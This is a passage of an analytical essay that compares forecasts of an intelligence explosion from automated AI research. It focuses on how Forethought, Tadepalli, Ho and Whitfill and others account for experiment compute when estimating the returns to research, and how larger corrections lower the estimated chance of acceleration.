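Forethought estimates that a doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings in the number of copies, which means that a model trained with twice the effective compute does as much research as four copies of its predecessor. It cites small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Its final estimate of 1.2 would fall to almost exactly 1 with the figure from the experiments and rise to about 1.5 with the human figure.

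In an appendix to the same paper, Forethought leaves out capability and estimates r only from how fast AI systems become cheaper to run. It again starts from 1.4, then lowers the estimate to about 1 because, by the reasoning behind the Chinchilla rule, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model of given ability by only a factor of two to four. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that cut running costs directly, such as distillation, storing a model's numbers at lower precision, and sending easy tasks to smaller models. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

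But this calculation leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and for ideas getting harder to find by 2030. Applying the three downward factors from the table would lower the range of 1 to 2 to between 0.3 and 0.6. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends on capability gains being worth much more than the efficiency gains that produce them. That may well be true, since companies usually prefer a better model to a cheaper one, but there is little evidence for how large the effect is.

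### The cut for experiment compute

Only the step from 4 to 3, a reduction of a quarter, corrects for growth in experiment compute. At OpenAI's growth rates, that reduction corresponds to a compute share of about 0.18. If compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, the same reduction would correspond to a share of 0.25.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Forethought gives labor and compute equal shares of 0.5. The divisor in the correction formula is then 1 plus the ratio of compute's growth rate to labor's. It is 2 if the two grew equally fast, about 2.5 at OpenAI's rates, and 3 if compute grew twice as fast as labor. These divisors would lower the estimate of 4 to between 1.3 and 2, rather than to 3.

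A divisor of 3 is plausible for the computer vision data. The number of authors in that field grew at a log rate of about 0.64 a year, so the divisor would be 3 if experiment compute grew at twice that rate, 1.28, or by a factor of 3.6 a year. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about that fast from 2022 to 2025, but nobody seems to have measured experiment compute for computer vision over the decade the estimate covers.

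The equal shares have a large effect on Forethought's estimate of how fast the explosion would start. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor. With compute fixed and equal shares, its simple model of research implies that progress would be only about 15 times as fast. The thirtyfold gain in speed contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, and the thirtyfold gain in numbers contributes only 2.8 because some work is duplicated. Compute is therefore a serious constraint in the estimate of initial speed, but only a mild one in the estimate of whether progress would accelerate.

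Forethought gives two reasons for its smaller cut of a quarter. It argues that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so growing compute never increased their number, and that experiments hold back post-training work much less. If the argument about large experiments were entirely right, no reduction would be needed. The cut can be read as a compromise between that view and the full correction, but it leans heavily toward the optimistic side, and the evidence on the size of useful experiments is too weak to justify that.

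The point about post-training doesn't close the gap either. Post-training accounts for 1.2 of the 4 in the chain. Even if that part needed no experiment compute and the remaining 2.8 were only halved, the smallest correction that equal shares allow, the total would be 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6. At OpenAI's growth rates, the total would be 2.3.

Another problem is that the simulation draws the returns to labor and labor's exponent, λ · (1−ε), independently, although a smaller share for labor lowers both in the model's equations. Forethought defends the independent draws by arguing that the best evidence is about the returns themselves, which can be measured directly as the growth of outputs divided by the growth of inputs. But when the input is researchers, that ratio equals the returns to labor at fixed compute only if compute had no effect on progress or did not grow. The ratio is therefore the same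 labor-only estimate, used in a model that was built to include compute.

### What a larger cut does to the odds

In a log-uniform range that runs from a third of the median m to three times the median, the chance that r is above 1 is

ln(3m) / ln 9

The table applies this to Forethought's chain, changing only the divisor for experiment compute. The factor of three in either direction and the reduction of three tenths by 2030 stay the same. Forethought reports the chance of about 60 percent for its own assumptions, and the other results are new calculations.

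| Divisor for experiment compute | Median | Chance that progress accelerates at first | Same chance without the 9/16 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (Forethought) | 1.18 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 (compute grew as fast as labor) | 0.79 | 39% | 65% |
| 2.5 (OpenAI's growth rates) | 0.63 | 29% | 55% |
| 3 (compute grew twice as fast) | 0.53 | 21% | 47% |

If researchers and compute contributed equally to past progress, the implied divisors lower the chance of acceleration from 58 percent to between 21 and 39 percent, so the forecast no longer makes an explosion more likely than not.

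The last column matters because the 9/16 step may count some of the gains from scale twice. A forecaster who has already given compute half the credit may have included some of those gains in that half. Dropping the 9/16 step brings the most pessimistic case back to 47 percent.

Forethought's two reductions for fixed hardware together lower the estimate from 4 to 1.7, a factor of about 2.4. Equal shares imply a similar reduction for experiment compute alone, so someone who thinks few software gains depend on scale could accept the 58 percent while rejecting Forethought's reasoning. If scale accounts for a quarter of the progress, as an s of 0.35 would imply, and the correction for experiment compute uses OpenAI's growth rates, the result is 42 percent.

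Forethought assumes that software has recently been doubling every 3 months, which provides a check that doesn't rely on computer vision. It starts from Epoch AI's doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency, shortens this to 6 to include post-training, and halves that to convert efficiency into capability. A 3-month doubling time is a log rate of 2.77 a year. Dividing by OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 gives a labor-only estimate of 3.3, somewhat below the 4 in the chain. With equal shares and OpenAI's compute growth, the returns to labor at fixed compute are 1.29, or 0.90 after the expected decline by 2030. The chance of acceleration is then 45 percent, or 19 percent with the 9/16 step.

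These percentages are only about whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation. Forethought's headline result is instead a chance of about 60 percent that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. That result also depends on the initial jump in speed, how quickly the returns change, and how far software is from its limits. Forethought counts software as half of recent progress, so three years of total progress means six years of software progress.

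A lower r would reduce this chance too, but progress could still be fast. With the most pessimistic median in the table, 0.53, and Forethought's central values for the initial speedup (8 times) and labor's exponent (0.3), each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the one before. If r stayed at 0.53, software would still double about 11 times in the first year, compared with 4 times a year at the recent pace. This equals nearly three years of software progress, or about 1.4 years of AI progress overall. The initial speedup would also be smaller if compute mattered more. With a compute share of 0.67, the simple model that gave a speedup of 15 times gives about 6 times.

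### A forecast that leaves experiments out

Tadepalli objects to treating a more capable AI system as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. In the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that people have to do.

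An explosion then requires two things. AI systems must become cheaper to run on the tasks they can already do, quickly enough for the supply of AI labor to keep up as ideas get harder to find. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink quickly enough that those tasks don't hold everything else back. Each requirement has its own returns, and both must be above 1.

For efficiency, the calculation is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The denominator comes from staff growth alone, and its uncertainty range is 0.64 to 1.15. Experiment compute enters only through the upper end, which is Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for labor and compute. Tadepalli sets the lower end to mirror it, so including compute doesn't change the median.

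Even using 1.15 throughout, which would lower the returns to 0.80 by accounting for past compute growth, would make only half of the correction. Holding future compute fixed, with the same compute share of 0.67, would lower them further to 0.26.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Larger training runs produced part of that growth, so Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of it as software progress. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, to find how quickly a longer horizon shrinks the share left to people. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with a wide interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This calculation removes the effect of training compute from the numerator but uses the same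 staff growth in the denominator.

Both requirements hold in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the input ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. Tadepalli also says that the model leaves out experiment compute, and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

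Adding experiments as a Cobb-Douglas input would divide both returns by the same number. With a compute share of 0.40 and OpenAI's compute growth, that number is about 2. The capability returns would fall to 1.7, still above 1, but the efficiency returns would fall to 0.53. The efficiency requirement would hold in about 7 percent of draws, down from 56 percent. With a compute share of 0.22, it would hold in about a quarter. These are new calculations from Tadepalli's distributions. The odds fall faster than in Forethought's forecast because extreme values of the efficiency returns are less likely here.

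Leaving experiments out also affects Tadepalli's advice about which data to collect. In the model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth of research input would remove 11 percent. Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency are the most valuable to collect. But the compute share isn't one of the model's inputs, so the comparison can't show whether measuring that share would be even more valuable.

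The efficiency figure partly corrects for scale, because the 0.92 includes the estimate of 0.09 for gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Without that estimate, the returns would be 1.26 instead of 1.07.

### Forecasts that keep compute separate

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. Tadepalli gives r as 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) for language models and 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) for computer vision. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

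They discuss compute separately, as one of several frictions, and call the evidence on it mixed. This separation is reasonable, but it means that the tenfold figure applies only if experiments don't slow progress. Readers who remember only that figure will overestimate what the historical data support.

If Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers already reflect growth in compute, the only correction left is to multiply their estimates by 1 − ε, where ε is the compute share. The corrected estimate for language models is above 1 if ε is below 0.47. It is 1.13 when ε is 0.40 and 0.62 when ε is 0.67. For computer vision, the corresponding estimates are 0.76 and 0.42. If the counts mostly reflect the number of researchers, all four estimates should be lower.

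Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) include experiment compute in the denominator from the start, along with staff and the compute that runs AI researchers. Their rough figures give returns to labor of 1 − ε at fixed compute, and are more an illustration of the method than a forecast. Tadepalli says their paper focuses on effects that a company could measure directly, while his own task model needs more assumptions but can make better use of historical data.

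Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario relies less on returns to research and more on how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without help. Compute affects the forecast through its estimates of how much AI labor would speed up that work. Forethought reports that, after allowing for limits on experiments, they estimated a speedup of 5 times from AI systems that match the best human coders and 417 times from systems that surpass human researchers. Forethought roughly calculates that its own model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario. Recalculating r for past compute growth would not directly change Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, but a higher compute share would lower the speedups.

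### How far a measured value can be extended

All the forecasts based on returns assume that a value estimated from the past helps predict a much longer stretch of future progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines that assumption mathematically, without fitting a model to past labor or compute. In the Jones equation, returns stay the same as software improves, so a value above 1 guarantees that acceleration continues. If returns can change, as in the more general equations Ord considers, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak returns could become strong later, or the reverse.

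Forethought assumes that r falls evenly to zero, but acknowledges that this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop early because further progress needs huge experiments, or they might stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of its limits.

Ord still treats measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it. He suggests also tracking how the returns change over time and how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If AI systems need some minimum time to build a better successor, progress can accelerate for a while but can't approach the infinite speed that the simple equation implies. He also points out that small differences near the threshold lead to completely different futures, while measurements of AI progress are rough. This concern applies strongly to central estimates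 of 1.07 and 1.2, which are close to the threshold.

Ord's own version of the Jones equation, like Tadepalli's model, lacks a separate term for experiments. He describes such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. This is true of the AI labor they describe, but a model without experiments could still overstate progress if research needs more compute than the equation allows for.

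### The forecasts side by side

The table lists what each forecast counts as research input and how it deals with experiment compute. The returns are the sources' own figures, after any correction. For Ho and Whitfill, the table gives the central estimates for language models before and after dividing by three.

| Forecast | Research input | Experiment compute | Returns | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
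| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | Number of researchers | Halved the estimate for fixed hardware, including scale | 0.5 to 2 | Explosion "at least decently likely" |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Number of researchers | Cut by a quarter, with a separate factor of 9/16 for scale | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | About 60% chance that progress accelerates at first |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Number of papers | Divided by three | 1.89, then 0.63 | Central estimates fall below 1 |
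| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Number of papers, from Ho and Whitfill | Discussed separately, with no change to r | 1.2 to 1.9 | Explosion possible, evidence on compute mixed |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Staff, experiment compute and compute for AI researchers | Included in research input | 1 − ε, with rough figures | Companies should measure the effects directly |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Staff | Outside the model | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency | Both requirements hold in 49% of draws |
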